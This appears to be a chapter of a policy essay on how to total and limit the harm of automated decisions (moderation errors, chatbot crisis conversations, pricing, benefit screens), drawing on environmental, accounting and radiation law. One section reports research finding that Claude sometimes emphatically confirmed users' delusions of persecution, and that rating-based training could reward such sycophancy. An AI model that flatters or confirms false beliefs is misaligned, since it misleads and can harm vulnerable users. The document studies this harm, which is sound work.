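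Meta preferred to emphasise that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Users posted hundreds of billions of items in the quarter, so that figure is compatible with 573,000 mistakes a day. An ordinary user can use the percentage of all posts to judge how likely she is to lose a given post. The percentage of removals that were mistaken is more useful to someone whose post has just disappeared, and a regulator can use the daily count to see how many mistakes there are to correct.

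Particle.news reports Meta's claim that weekly mistakes had fallen by more than 90% since January 2025, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. If 573,000 daily mistakes remained after that fall, there must have been more than 5.7 million a day before it. At the error rate Meta gave for December 2024, it would then have been removing at least 29 million items a day, which seems high given that it spoke only of "millions". Perhaps Meta counted different things as mistakes in the two figures. A regulator who wanted to set a limit on mistakes would first have to define what counts as one.

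Meta had also relaxed its rules in January 2025, lifting restrictions on several political topics. A company can reduce its errors this way without getting any better at judging posts. If reviewers and software often misapply a rule against insults, dropping the rule ends those mistakes, but it also leaves up the insults they used to remove correctly. Meta's error rate for removals does not include harmful posts that stay up, so it can't show whether users were better off overall.

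The rate is estimated from samples that people check. Meta's *Precision metric* acknowledges that these people sometimes mislabel posts, and says that a second person may check a sample, with a third to settle disagreements. The rate covers most but not all of Meta's enforcement actions. It also measures decisions against Meta's own rules, so removing a harmless post counts as correct if the post broke a foolish rule. As Keller objected, an error rate also doesn't show how serious each mistake is.

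The European Union launched the DSA Transparency Database in September 2023 to let outsiders examine content moderation. Companies had previously published mostly totals covering six months or more. According to *Automated Transparency* (2024), the Digital Services Act now requires online platforms to report each moderation decision to the database separately and without undue delay. Each report states what the platform did, such as removing a post, demoting it or suspending the account. The reports also record whether software found the post and whether the decision was fully, partly or not at all automated, according to *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023). Researchers can therefore count a platform's fully automated removals on any given day.

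The researcher can't tell from these reports how many mistakes platforms made, because the database lists what platforms decided but not whether an independent reviewer would agree. A platform that reported 500,000 fully automated removals in a day would have made 10,000 mistakes if 2% were wrong and 100,000 if 20% were wrong. Meta's own error rate would not provide the number either, because it is a worldwide figure that does not separate automated decisions from human ones.

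The information also comes from the platforms themselves, as *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) emphasises. The law requires them to explain each decision as precisely as reasonably possible but doesn't define that standard. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) describes a form with 35 fields and cites research finding that most explanations state only that a post violated the platform's terms. An investigator who suspects that one faulty rule caused thousands of removals may therefore be unable to tell which ones it caused.

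Ordinary ranking is a bigger omission. The Act defines content moderation as action against posts that may be illegal or against the platform's terms. A platform therefore has to report demoting a post for breaking its rules, but not showing a lawful post to fewer people because it predicts they will find it dull. The invented company could change the order of every post in 10 million feeds before an election without adding an entry to the database. This supports Douek's argument for looking beyond individual posts, because even a complete list of moderation decisions would leave out the change in ranking policy.

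### Signs of crisis in chatbot conversations

A company can change how its chatbot replies to everyone at once, even though chatbots have no shared feed, and a problem in a tiny share of conversations can involve many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It estimates that about 0.15% have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% may have become unusually attached to the chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplies these shares by the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time, which gives about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each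 of the other groups.

Someone can be suicidal and attached to a chatbot at the same time, so adding these numbers to get almost 3 million people would be a mistake. Multiplying by 52 to get a yearly total would be worse, since many of the same people may appear every week.

OpenAI also warns that detecting such rare conversations produces false alarms. Suppose that 500 of every million users are in a psychotic or manic crisis. A detector that finds 80% of them correctly flags 400 people. If it also flags just 0.03% of the other users, it produces about 300 false alarms. It then flags 700 people in total, or 0.07% of users, and three in seven of them are not in crisis. The real number of people in crisis could also be higher than OpenAI's estimate, because a detector misses some people and others never mention their distress to a chatbot.

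Even a perfect count would not show how many people ChatGPT harmed. People had psychotic episodes and suicidal thoughts before chatbots existed, and some may tell a chatbot what they would not tell anyone else. A reply that persuades someone to call a crisis line may save their life. Estimating the harm would require knowing how often ChatGPT replies badly to people in crisis, and how often a bad reply leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If 1% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal intent received a bad reply, and 1% of those were worse off for it, 120 people would be harmed each week. If both rates were 10%, the total would be 12,000.

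OpenAI's figures don't show which of these is closer. The company estimates that an update made unsatisfactory replies 65% to 80% less common, but it did not say how common they still were in ordinary use. The updated model replied as intended in 91% of tests about self-harm and suicide, but OpenAI had chosen unusually difficult conversations for those tests. The clinicians who helped assess the replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. If the estimate is right, the update was a large improvement and shows how much one change to a model can do across hundreds of thousands of conversations.

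Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has tried to measure harm more directly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for those that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace her moral judgement with the chatbot's, or lead her to act against her own values. The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations. In some of these, Claude emphatically agreed with users who suspected that relatives or government agencies were secretly persecuting them.

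The researchers calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind. That is a useful indication of scale, but it depends on other chatbots' users resembling Claude's. About 40% of the conversations in the sample concerned software development, where the rate of moderate or severe potential was below 1%. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the rate was about 8%. A chatbot that people use mainly for personal advice could therefore have a much higher overall rate.

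The classification adds more uncertainty. In a test against human ratings on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's. Rating every moderate case as severe would also count as within one level, so the count of severe cases could still be well off.

Sharma and colleagues also stress the difference between potential and actual harm. A doctor could mislead patients about their health, but most patients are right to trust her. The researchers therefore looked for signs that harm had already occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief that Claude had confirmed, or sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 48,000 and 18,000 conversations.

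These figures are better evidence of harm than a count of people in distress. The researchers consider them underestimates, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it. But they don't show how many of these users would have held the same beliefs or made the same mistakes without Claude. A man who already thinks his neighbours are spying on him may confront them whatever a chatbot tells him. The study also examined conversations one at a time, so it can't show whether many conversations together change a society in the way Kulveit and colleagues fear.

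The figures most relevant to company policy come from a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for these problems became more common. The researchers don't know why, and the kinds of people who submitted ratings may have changed. Users were also more likely than usual to give a thumbs-up to conversations with this potential. Companies often train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies. If a company relied too heavily on such ratings, it could make its chatbot more likely to confirm false beliefs in millions of conversations, and its measure of user satisfaction would go up.

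## Which decisions belong in one total, and where a limit should lie

Suppose a law required extra scrutiny of any automated pricing policy that costs customers more than 100 million dollars a year. The grocery service's surcharge costs them 600 million, so the law should apply to it. But the company could avoid the scrutiny by replacing its pricing software with 50 regional models, each handling 40 million orders and collecting 12 million dollars, far below the limit. The law could also cover too much. Any general price rise of more than five cents an order would exceed the limit, even if the company was only passing on a higher price for milk.

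Regulators and accountants faced both problems long before automated pricing. American environmental agencies had to decide when many small projects amount to a large one, and accountants had to decide when small errors make a company's accounts misleading. Radiation authorities had to decide whether a dose that is trivial for one person still matters when millions receive it.

### Small projects in environmental law

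The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which dates from 1970, requires American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of what they build, fund or approve, but it doesn't forbid harmful projects. An agency has to write a full environmental impact statement only if the effects will be significant, which gives agencies and developers a reason to make projects look small.

In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office in charge of the process, wrote rules against this. Its *Terminology and Index* (2010), a later printing of those rules, defines a cumulative impact as the effect of an action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever carries them out. Such impacts can result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". An agency could not avoid a finding of significance by calling a project temporary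 or dividing it into small parts. The rules also counted adopting a policy or programme as an action, so an agency might have to study a policy before approving any project under it.

To decide which projects belonged in the same study, agencies first looked for "connected" actions. Two actions were connected if one automatically triggered the other, if one could not go ahead without the other, or if both were parts of a larger action and depended on it for their justification. A road that an agency approves in ten sections meets this test if no section is useful without the rest. The 50 regional pricing models probably don't, because each would be worth running without the other 49. The rules also grouped "cumulative" actions in one study if their combined impact was significant. That category would include the 50 models, but it has no obvious boundary, since the company's delivery fees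 also add to what customers pay.

Most minor projects avoided a long study under these rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in 2014 that full statements made up less than 1% of NEPA reviews, while about 95% were "categorical exclusions". These are classes of action, such as routine repairs, that an agency has already found to have no significant effect "individually or cumulatively". The agency considers the total once for the whole class, not for each repair. A regulator could exempt some price changes in the same way, such as those that only pass on a supplier's increase.

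The first Trump administration removed the 1978 definition in 2020. Under the replacement rules, as printed by the Council on Environmental Quality (2021), agencies were generally to disregard effects that were remote in time or place or came at the end of a long causal chain. The Biden administration restored cumulative effects in 2022. In February 2025, after an order from President Trump, the council withdrew all its NEPA rules, effective in April. *Guidance for Preparers of Cumulative Impact Analysis*, from California's transport department (Caltrans), now carries a notice of the repeal. The department has kept it online because parts of it are still useful under state environmental law. NEPA itself remains in force, and federal agencies follow their own procedures.

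A month after the withdrawal took effect, the Supreme Court narrowed what agencies have to study. Environmental groups and a Colorado county had challenged the Surface Transportation Board's approval of an 88-mile crude oil railway in Utah's Uinta Basin (ELR, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*). A lower court had faulted the Board for not properly studying the extra drilling at one end of the railway and the extra refining at the other. The justices reversed that decision 8–0. They held that the Board did not have to consider the effects of projects separate from the railway in time or place, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, add that an agency may leave out projects outside its control.

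Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* explains that the Court ruled as it did because courts must defer to agencies on these questions, and because the Act concerns the effects of "the proposed action", which was a railway, not an oil well. The Court also confirmed that an agency need not study effects it has no authority to prevent. Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues would have relied on that narrower point alone.

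It seems sensible to require each decision-maker to study only the combined effect of the decisions it controls. Under that rule, the grocery service would still have to study all 50 of its models together, because it controls all of them. But if the railway regulator leaves out the wells, and the officials who approve the wells leave out the railway, nobody studies the combined effect. Someone who controls neither project therefore has to add up the effects of both.

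### Small errors in company accounts

In the 1990s many American companies and their auditors treated an accounting error as immaterial, meaning too small to matter to investors, if it was below 5% of the figure it affected. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* quotes Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), complaining that some companies deliberately recorded errors within a percentage ceiling and then excused them as immaterial. His staff responded with the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999).

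The bulletin begins with a company whose errors together overstate its profit by 4%, with no single item wrong by more than 5%. The staff say the company may not assume from these percentages that the errors are immaterial. A 5% rule is acceptable as a first step, but the company and its auditor must then consider the circumstances. A small error is more likely to matter if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts or increases the managers' pay. The same reasoning applies to the election, where a shift of 40,000 votes matters more in a close race.

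Accountants must consider each error separately and then all of them together. If three errors each overstate profit by 2%, each is below a 5% limit, but together they overstate profit by 6%. Errors in opposite directions don't simply cancel out. If a company overstates both its revenue and its expenses by $50 million, its profit is correct, but investors still get a false idea of the size of the business.

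Small errors can also build up over the years. If a company's error in stating its debts grows by 2 million dollars a year, after five years the accounts are wrong by 10 million, even though the latest year added only 2 million. Another staff bulletin, No. 108, dealt with this more fully in 2006 and requires companies to test both numbers.

The staff thought investors would generally regard it as significant in itself if managers misstated earnings by an amount just short of a percentage threshold. Similarly, if the grocery service's emails showed that it chose 50 regions because 12 million dollars was safely below the limit, they would be strong evidence that the 50 models were really one policy.

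Bulletin 99 expresses the staff's views and is not a binding rule. When the SEC announced it, the chief accountant, Lynn Turner, said it broke no new ground. Still, a federal appeals court found it persuasive in 2000, and the SEC's acting chief accountant was still relying on it in 2022. Because the bulletin sets no fixed percentage, managers have no number to aim for, but honest managers can't be sure they have complied. The approach is workable in accounting partly because outside auditors review the books every year, and few operators of automated systems face anything similar.

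### A limit on each dose and on the sum

The closest parallel to the 30 cents is very small doses of radiation to very large numbers of people. Many household smoke detectors contain a little radioactive material, and licensing every owner would be absurd, so authorities exempt some uses of radiation from regulation.

In 1996 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the EU both adopted a two-part test. A practice could be exempted without further consideration if no member of the public was likely to receive more than about 10 microsieverts a year from it, roughly a day and a half of natural background radiation, and if the collective dose from a year of the practice was no more than about 1 man-sievert. A collective dose is the sum of the doses that a group's members receive, as ORISE's *2024 Summary* of radiation exposure explains. If each person receives 10 microsieverts, the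 collective dose is 1 man-sievert for 100,000 people and 400 man-sieverts for 40 million.

A practice above 1 man-sievert could still be exempted if an assessment showed that this was the best option. Exceeding the second limit therefore led to a study, but not automatically to regulation. A threshold that only triggers a study can be fairly low without much hindering harmless activities.

Later standards dropped the second limit. The IAEA's 2023 guide, *Application of the Concept of Exemption*, quotes the current test for artificial radioactive materials from the agency's 2014 standard. The test keeps the figure of about 10 microsieverts for any individual, allows up to 1,000 in unlikely scenarios, and sets no limit on the sum. The EU's 2013 directive made the same change. The IAEA standard still lets regulators exempt a practice if controlling it would bring no worthwhile reduction in doses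 or health risks. It allows no exemption for an unjustified practice, such as needlessly adding radioactive substances to toys, however small the dose. By analogy, a surcharge that depended on deceiving customers should not qualify for an exemption just because it was small.

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations guide most national rules, relied heavily on collective doses in the 1970s but later gave more weight to the individual. An ICRP draft on the scope of radiation protection traces the 10-microsievert figure to the principle of keeping each person's risk low. In its 2007 recommendations, the commission warned against using collective doses to predict deaths when the individual doses are trivial. For example, if a billion people each receive 10 microsieverts, the collective dose is 10,000 man-sieverts. At the usual estimate of about a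 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, that gives 500 predicted deaths. But nobody has measured any harm at 10 microsieverts. The prediction assumes that risk stays proportional to dose even at very low doses, which is a cautious assumption for planning but a weak basis for predicting deaths.

The commission is also concerned that a sum hides how the doses are distributed. One man-sievert could be 10 microsieverts each for 100,000 people or 100,000 microsieverts each for ten people, and the ten are much worse off. The commission still recommends collective doses for comparing ways to protect a defined group, such as the workers at one plant.

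The warning about uncertainty applies to the social media feed, where multiplying a barely detectable change in opinion by 10 million voters may just multiply an error. It doesn't apply to the grocery surcharge, because the company's accounts would confirm that customers who lose 30 cents on each of 2 billion orders lose 600 million dollars in total. How bad that loss is remains a moral question. The point about distribution applies to every total, since a loss of 50 million dollars could mean one dollar each for 50 million people or 5,000 dollars each for 10,000 people.

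### How to rejoin the 50 models

A law could require an operator to add up the effects of all the models it uses for the same kind of decision and the same objective. The grocery service's 50 models all set prices to maximize one company's profit, so their effects belong in one total of $600 million (50 × $12 million). Differences in their local data or prices don't change this.

Each part of this shared-objective test is necessary. Nearly everything a company does is meant to increase profit, so if the test didn't require "the same kind of decision", the company's pricing, advertising and staffing would all go into one total. If it didn't specify "an operator", the total would include rivals' prices, which the company can't change.

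The company could try to evade the test by giving half of the models a slightly different objective, such as revenue instead of profit. A regulator should then look at how the company runs them. If one manager can change all 50 models with a single instruction, or if they share one national profit target, they are one policy. If the regions are franchises whose owners choose their own software and can refuse instructions from head office, the models probably aren't one policy. When many independent owners buy the same software from a vendor that chooses the software's objective, the regulator should also add up the effects across that vendor's customers.

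Under the IAEA's radiation guide, an operator can't treat a bulk quantity of material as several moderate quantities to get an easier exemption, and it must add up the radioactivity at all locations within one authorised facility. But if one owner has facilities at separate sites, each site counts separately. This may work for radiation, because a person who lives beside one site usually lives far from the others. In the grocery case, the same rule would count each of the 50 regional models separately, so the limit wouldn't apply to their combined total.

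A very large company will always exceed a limit on its total, even if it does nothing unusual, but it need not write a new assessment for every price change. The 1978 environmental rules allowed "tiering", in which an agency wrote one broad statement about a programme and then shorter ones about particular projects. The grocery service could likewise assess its national pricing objective once and add a few pages about any region where the software behaved differently.

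### Period and baseline

A company can also spread a policy over time. If the grocery service adds one cent at a time, each step costs customers only 20 million dollars a year. Adding up all changes over 12 months would catch 30 such steps if they all fell within one year. But if the company added three cents a year for ten years, the change each year would be 60 million dollars, short of 100 million.

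The two accounting tests solve this problem. The company would calculate both the change over the past year and the total change since its last assessment. After the second year, the six-cent surcharge would cost customers 120 million dollars a year, exceeding the limit.

Any such calculation needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the sign of the result. Suppose caseworkers wrongly ended 15,000 benefits a year before the agency introduced its screen, which wrongly ends 10,000. The screen adds 10,000 wrongful endings compared with no eligibility checks, but prevents 5,000 compared with the caseworkers. It adds 6,000 compared with the same software at a cut-off of 80, which wrongly ends 4,000.

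The environmental rules required agencies to consider both taking no action and reasonable alternatives, and automated decisions also need more than one baseline. Comparing the screen with no checks is the best way to decide whether its effect is large enough to examine, because 10,000 people need their benefits back whether or not the caseworkers were worse. Comparing it with caseworkers is useful for deciding whether to keep it, but an agency that used only that comparison could avoid scrutiny whenever its old practice had been bad enough.

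For prices, the best starting point for a baseline is the human practice that the software replaced. "No system" doesn't work as a baseline because someone has to set a price even without the software. If the grocery service's staff used to add a fixed margin to the wholesale price, a regulator can apply that margin to today's wholesale prices. When wholesale milk prices rise, the baseline rises too, so the company can pass on the increase without using up any of its limit. This makes general price rises much less likely to exceed the limit.

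A human baseline becomes less reliable over time, because after ten years nobody knows how the staff would have responded to new competitors. The company could instead keep a random 1% of its customers, or 400,000 people, on the old pricing rule and compare what they pay with what other customers pay for the same goods. Some customers would resent paying different prices from their neighbours, as Instacart discovered, but the comparison would give the company and the regulator an up-to-date baseline.

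### Gains, losses and luck

Suppose the grocery service charged shoppers 600 million dollars a year more in towns where it had no competitors and 600 million less in cities where it had several. The net effect would be zero, but the lower prices in the cities would not help people in the towns. Both older fields restrict this kind of netting. The SEC staff do not let one error excuse another, and under the 1978 rules of the Council on Environmental Quality, an effect could be significant even if the agency believed it was beneficial on balance.

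A complete ban on netting would go too far. Suppose the company randomly charges one dollar more or less than its usual price on each order, and every customer places 50 orders a year. The increases alone add up to 1 billion dollars. If the regulator nets gains against losses for each customer, most of them cancel out, and the customers who paid more overall lose about 112 million dollars in total. If the regulator nets across all customers, the total is zero. This harmless experiment therefore exceeds a 100-million-dollar limit under the first two methods.

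The best rule is probably to let each person's gains offset their own losses over the year, but not to let one group's gains offset another group's losses. Bad luck that falls on no particular group should not count. In the experiment, nobody could have predicted who would lose, so no group had worse prospects than any other, whereas everyone in the towns without competitors could expect to pay more.

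Benefits to other people still matter when officials decide whether to allow the policy. If the surcharge pays for higher wages for drivers, that may be a good reason to keep it, but the company should still include the 600 million dollars in its report.

### Several operators

Adding up the effects of separate operators' decisions is harder because none of them can see the others' records. The 1978 environmental rules required each agency to consider its own action together with everyone else's. A company could do the same for its pricing decisions only if its competitors shared their data, which might help the companies collude.

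Radiation authorities avoid the problem by setting the limit for each source low enough to leave room for others. The IAEA guide explains that its exemption levels use 10 microsieverts, the lower end of the range that experts consider trivial, because one person may be exposed to several exempt sources. Ten sources at the full limit would give that person 100 microsieverts, the top of the range.

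Lawmakers could do the same with money. If they thought no household should lose more than 1,000 dollars a year to automated pricing, and expected each household to deal with about ten large operators, they would set the limit at 100 dollars per operator. But the estimate of ten may be too low. In the earlier example, 100 companies each take 15 dollars, so the household loses 1,500 dollars even though every company is far below the limit. A regulator would need to survey households from time to time and lower the limit if their total losses grew too large.

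### The paired limit in the three invented cases

The SEC bulletin quotes a former chairman's advice that companies ordinarily should not spend thousands of dollars to conserve hundreds. A limit on the total can follow the same principle. If an assessment costs C and prevents a share s of the losses on average, it pays for itself only if

total loss > C ÷ s.

Suppose an assessment costs 1 million dollars. Companies will resist giving up a profitable surcharge, so assessments of pricing policies might prevent only 1% of the losses on average, and the limit should be 100 million dollars. But an agency has little reason to defend its own mistakes, so an assessment of a benefit screen might prevent half of the losses. The limit should then be 2 million dollars, or 400 wrongly ended benefits at 5,000 dollars each. This is a good argument for stricter limits on errors than on prices, although the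 percentages are guesses. If assessments of pricing prevented 10% of the losses, the limit should be 10 million dollars.

A paired limit could exempt an operator from an assessment only if its policy costs customers or claimants no more than 100 million dollars a year in total and no more than 400 people lose over 100 dollars each. It allows 400 such losses because any large system will occasionally make a bad mistake, such as charging someone twice for a month of groceries.

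| Invented case | Limit per person | Limit on the total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery prices | Within it: 15 dollars on average, 62 for a household that orders four times a week | Exceeds it: 600 million dollars | Assessment |
| Benefit renewals | Exceeds it: 10,000 people lose 5,000 dollars each | Within it: 50 million dollars | Assessment |
| Feed ranking | No money lost | No money lost | Needs a different unit |

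The per-person limit covers the benefit screen, which the limit on the total would exempt, and the reverse is true of the grocery surcharge. The per-person limit is also hard to avoid by splitting the system, because 10,000 claimants would still lose 5,000 dollars each if the agency divided its screen into 50 regional ones. But the errors would then average 200 per region, which could fall within an allowance of 400 for each region, so the shared-objective test has to apply to both limits.

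Whether the grocery surcharge exceeds the limit depends on what lawmakers count as a loss. The full 600 million dollars that customers pay is far above the limit, but the surcharge is exempt if lawmakers count only the net loss to society, which was 43 million dollars in the earlier example. A transfer can be unjust even if it wastes nothing, so the full amount is a better trigger for a study, which can then consider who received the money.

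A limit for the feed could be based on the posts the company shows people, which it can measure, because it can't reliably detect a shift of 0.2 percentage points in the vote without experimenting on a large part of the electorate. A law could require an assessment if, in the two months before an election, a ranking change replaces at least one in 50 of the political posts shown to more than a million voters. The invented change would exceed this limit if it replaced that share of posts for all 10 million voters. A second limit could apply if the company replaces more than a fifth of the political posts shown to more than 1,000 voters. This would catch a company that filled the feeds of 50,000 undecided voters with one party's posts, which could matter as much in a close race even though it reaches only 0.5% of the electorate.

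These limits apply to exposure rather than harm, so they will catch some changes that affect no votes and miss smaller changes that are unusually persuasive. But the company can check them from its own records before the election, whereas an estimate of the votes affected might arrive months afterwards and still be disputed.

### Users, decisions or harm

A simpler law would count users, as the Digital Services Act does with its threshold of 45 million. Another option is to count decisions. The table compares both with a limit on estimated harm, using invented limits of 5 million users and 100 million decisions a year.

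| What the law counts | Ease of checking | Grocery service | Benefit screen | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Easy, and possible before launch | Above: 40 million | Below: 2 million | A large audience may suffer no harm |
| Decisions | Easy from logs, once the law defines a decision | Above: 2 billion | Below: 2 million | Operators can combine or divide decisions |
| Estimated harm | Hard, and needs a baseline | Above the total limit | Above the per-person limit | The estimate may be wrong |

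Both simple counts miss the benefit screen. A limit of 1 million users would include it, but it would also include a popular weather app that harms nobody. Decisions are also hard to count because nobody can observe where one ends and the next begins. If a typical basket contains 20 items, the grocery service makes either 2 billion decisions a year or 40 billion, depending on whether each basket or each price counts as one decision.

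Estimates of harm are less precise but often precise enough to show whether a policy exceeds the limit. Suppose an estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The true cost of the grocery surcharge would then be between 200 million and 1.8 billion dollars, so it would be above the limit. A policy with an estimated cost of 10 million dollars would be below the limit, since its true cost could be at most 30 million. Only policies with estimates between about 33 million and 300 million dollars would be in doubt. The law could require an assessment whenever the upper end of the range exceeds the limit. This would bring in some harmless policies, but it would also give companies a reason to keep good records, since a narrower range would make an assessment less likely.

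It makes sense to start with a simple count of the people affected and then estimate the losses, much as the SEC's staff accept the 5% rule as a first step. Any operator whose system decides about more than, say, 100,000 people a year would have to roughly estimate the losses. This first limit has to be low because it should exclude only systems that are too small to cause much harm in total. Even a low limit would miss a system that wrongly denies 500 people an urgent operation, so a list of sensitive uses like Colorado's would still be necessary.

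Some companies will try to stay just below any limit, but they have less to gain from this if their duties increase gradually. The IAEA guide describes several steps between exemption and full control. Operators of radiation sources that pose very little risk only have to notify the regulator. Those whose sources pose a low or moderate risk have to register and submit a safety assessment, and those with higher-risk sources need a licence and a more detailed assessment. Similar rules could require the grocery service to report its total at 50 million dollars and publish an assessment at 100 million. If it cut its surcharge from 6 cents to 4.9 to stay below the higher limit, it would still have to report 98 million dollars, and customers would save 22 million.

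## Whether a large total should put the whole policy under human authority

The grocery service could publish an assessment that puts the cost of its surcharge at 600 million dollars a year, and still keep the surcharge. An assessment informs people about a policy but gives nobody the power to change it. Some writers think people should get that power when the total is large enough. Others prefer human review of individual cases, making operators pay for harm, letting users choose, or using software to monitor the software.

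### The Non-Delegable Core

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed case for human authority based on accountability. If a decision governs other people, somebody must answer for it, and others must be able to punish, remove or overrule that person. Even a perfect record of what software did doesn't make it accountable in this sense, because nobody can vote it out of office.

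They conclude that governments can't legitimately leave certain decisions to software, however well it performs, and they call these decisions the Non-Delegable Core. A single decision belongs to it if it involves fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or a moral judgement that nobody could fully specify in advance. A judge who sets bail must therefore take part in the decision itself, rather than only check a sample of results afterwards.

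Their accumulation argument extends this to minor decisions. Every decision in a welfare system may have an official who answers for it and a route for challenging it, but the pattern across all the decisions has neither. The system may disadvantage one group year after year without anyone intending it, and an appeal against one decision cannot change the pattern. Engin and colleagues hold that effects on this scale are not legitimate if nobody can trace, challenge or correct them. Involving a person in each decision wouldn't help, because each person would see only their own case. Engin and colleagues call for an institution that continuously monitors the whole population and has the power to correct what it finds. Their main examples are content moderation and ranking.

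Engin and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people wrote the rules, so decisions under those rules are already human decisions. They reply that the core consists of decisions for which no rule written in advance is adequate, so the people who wrote the rules can't have decided the unforeseen case. This reply is convincing for bail but less so for a feed or a price, where the operator can change the rule the next day. It still counts against a board that approves a policy once and never reviews it.

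Another objection is that a second AI system could oversee the first. Supporters of human authority reply that this only adds another step to the review, which still doesn't end with a person who understands the decision and answers for it.

Engin and colleagues think the strongest objection is that software can be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest. They accept this but reply that it improves what the system does, not who answers for it. The reply is correct, but it doesn't show how much accountability is worth. If caseworkers would wrongly end 15,000 benefits a year and the screen wrongly ends 10,000, many claimants would prefer the screen, even though a caseworker is easier to discipline. Engin and colleagues themselves say that a government fails the public if it declines to use a system that would clearly improve people's lives. However, the conflict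 between reducing errors and keeping someone accountable mostly disappears when people have authority over the policy rather than over each case, because the agency can keep the screen and still have a senior official answer for its 10,000 errors.

They leave several questions to later research, including where the core begins in each field, what the monitoring institutions should look like, and how to make accumulated effects visible. They don't say how large an effect must be before monitoring should start, so a regulator would still need something like the paired limit. They think the state is best placed to monitor, because a platform ultimately answers to its shareholders, but they admit that many states lack the technical ability.

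The core is also narrower than the accumulation argument might suggest. Engin and colleagues define it, for patterns across many decisions, by damage to a society's ability to inform and govern itself. They also say the core does not apply where no fundamental right, coercive power or irreversible consequence is at stake. The grocery surcharge involves none of these, so the case for human authority over prices has to rest on the money involved.

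### Hearings for cases, politics for rules

American constitutional law made a similar distinction long before computers. In Londoner v. Denver (1908), a local board had decided which landowners should pay for paving a street and how much each owed. The Supreme Court held that the landowners had a right to a hearing, because the decision affected a small number of people, each on individual grounds.

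In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion. Two state boards had ordered a 40% increase in the valuation of all taxable property in Denver, and a company that owned land there complained that it had no chance to object. Justice Holmes answered that when a rule applies to more than a few people, they can't all have a direct voice in making it. Their only protection in a complex society, he wrote, is "their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule".

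A claimant whose file contains another person's income is like the landowners in Londoner, and she needs a hearing. The screen's cut-off of 70 is more like the 40% increase, because it applies to 2 million people and a hearing about one of them would not settle whether the cut-off is right.

But Holmes assumed that the people under a rule have some power over its makers. Claimants can vote, but that is a weak check if an engineer chose the cut-off and no minister ever heard of it. Customers of the grocery service don't elect its managers, although they can shop elsewhere if there are other shops. A voter who deletes the social media app still has to live under the government that its other users helped to elect. The two rulings concern only what the constitution demands of public bodies, so they don't require anyone to supervise a company. But under those rulings, people could be denied a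 hearing about a general rule because they had a political check instead, and people under an automated policy may have neither a hearing nor a political check.

### Five powers

The weakest form of human authority over a policy is a named owner, a senior person who publicly answers for the totals but whom nobody outside can overrule. Even this would sometimes be an improvement. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to people who had received welfare, and officials gradually removed human review. Hundreds of thousands of the debts were unlawful, and as Engin and colleagues point out, it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

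A stronger power is to require an authority's approval of what the software will maximise before the operator can use the software. Canada's approval ranks for federal systems are similar. A cap on effects limits the result but lets the operator choose the method. Suspension lets an authority stop a policy while it investigates. An expiry rule ends the policy on a fixed date unless the authority renews it.

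Expiry is the strongest because the policy ends if officials do nothing. If they only have the power to suspend it, a busy or timid office will leave it running. Renewal can become a habit, though. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress passed surveillance powers with expiry dates and then repeatedly extended them, and three of them lapsed only in 2020.

| Power | Grocery prices | Benefit renewals | Feed ranking |
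|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | A director signs the yearly total | A senior official signs both error rates | A director signs each ranking change before an election |
| Approval of the objective | A regulator agrees to what the software maximises | A minister decides how much worse a wrongful ending is than a wrongful renewal | An outside body agrees to what the feed promotes |
| Cap on effects | 100 million dollars a year above the old pricing rule | 4,000 wrongful endings a year | One in 50 political posts replaced before an election |
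| Suspension | The old pricing rule returns | Payments continue until someone checks the file | The old ranking returns |
| Expiry | The surcharge ends after a year unless the regulator renews it | The cut-off lapses after two years unless the minister renews it | A new ranking lapses before each campaign unless the outside body renews it |

A cap on wrongful endings alone could increase wrongful renewals. The agency could meet a limit of 4,000 wrongful endings by raising its cut-off to 80, but it would then wrongly renew 50,000 benefits instead of 30,000. Either the cap should cover both errors, or the minister should first decide how to weigh them.

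The right power also depends on how fast the operator can undo the effect. Suppose the policy continues during a 90-day investigation. The surcharge will take about 148 million dollars, and the company can refund all of it using its order records. The screen will wrongly end nearly 2,500 benefits. The agency can restart payments within days, but this won't undo an eviction. The social media company can restore its old ranking within an hour, but this helps only if it happens before polling day.

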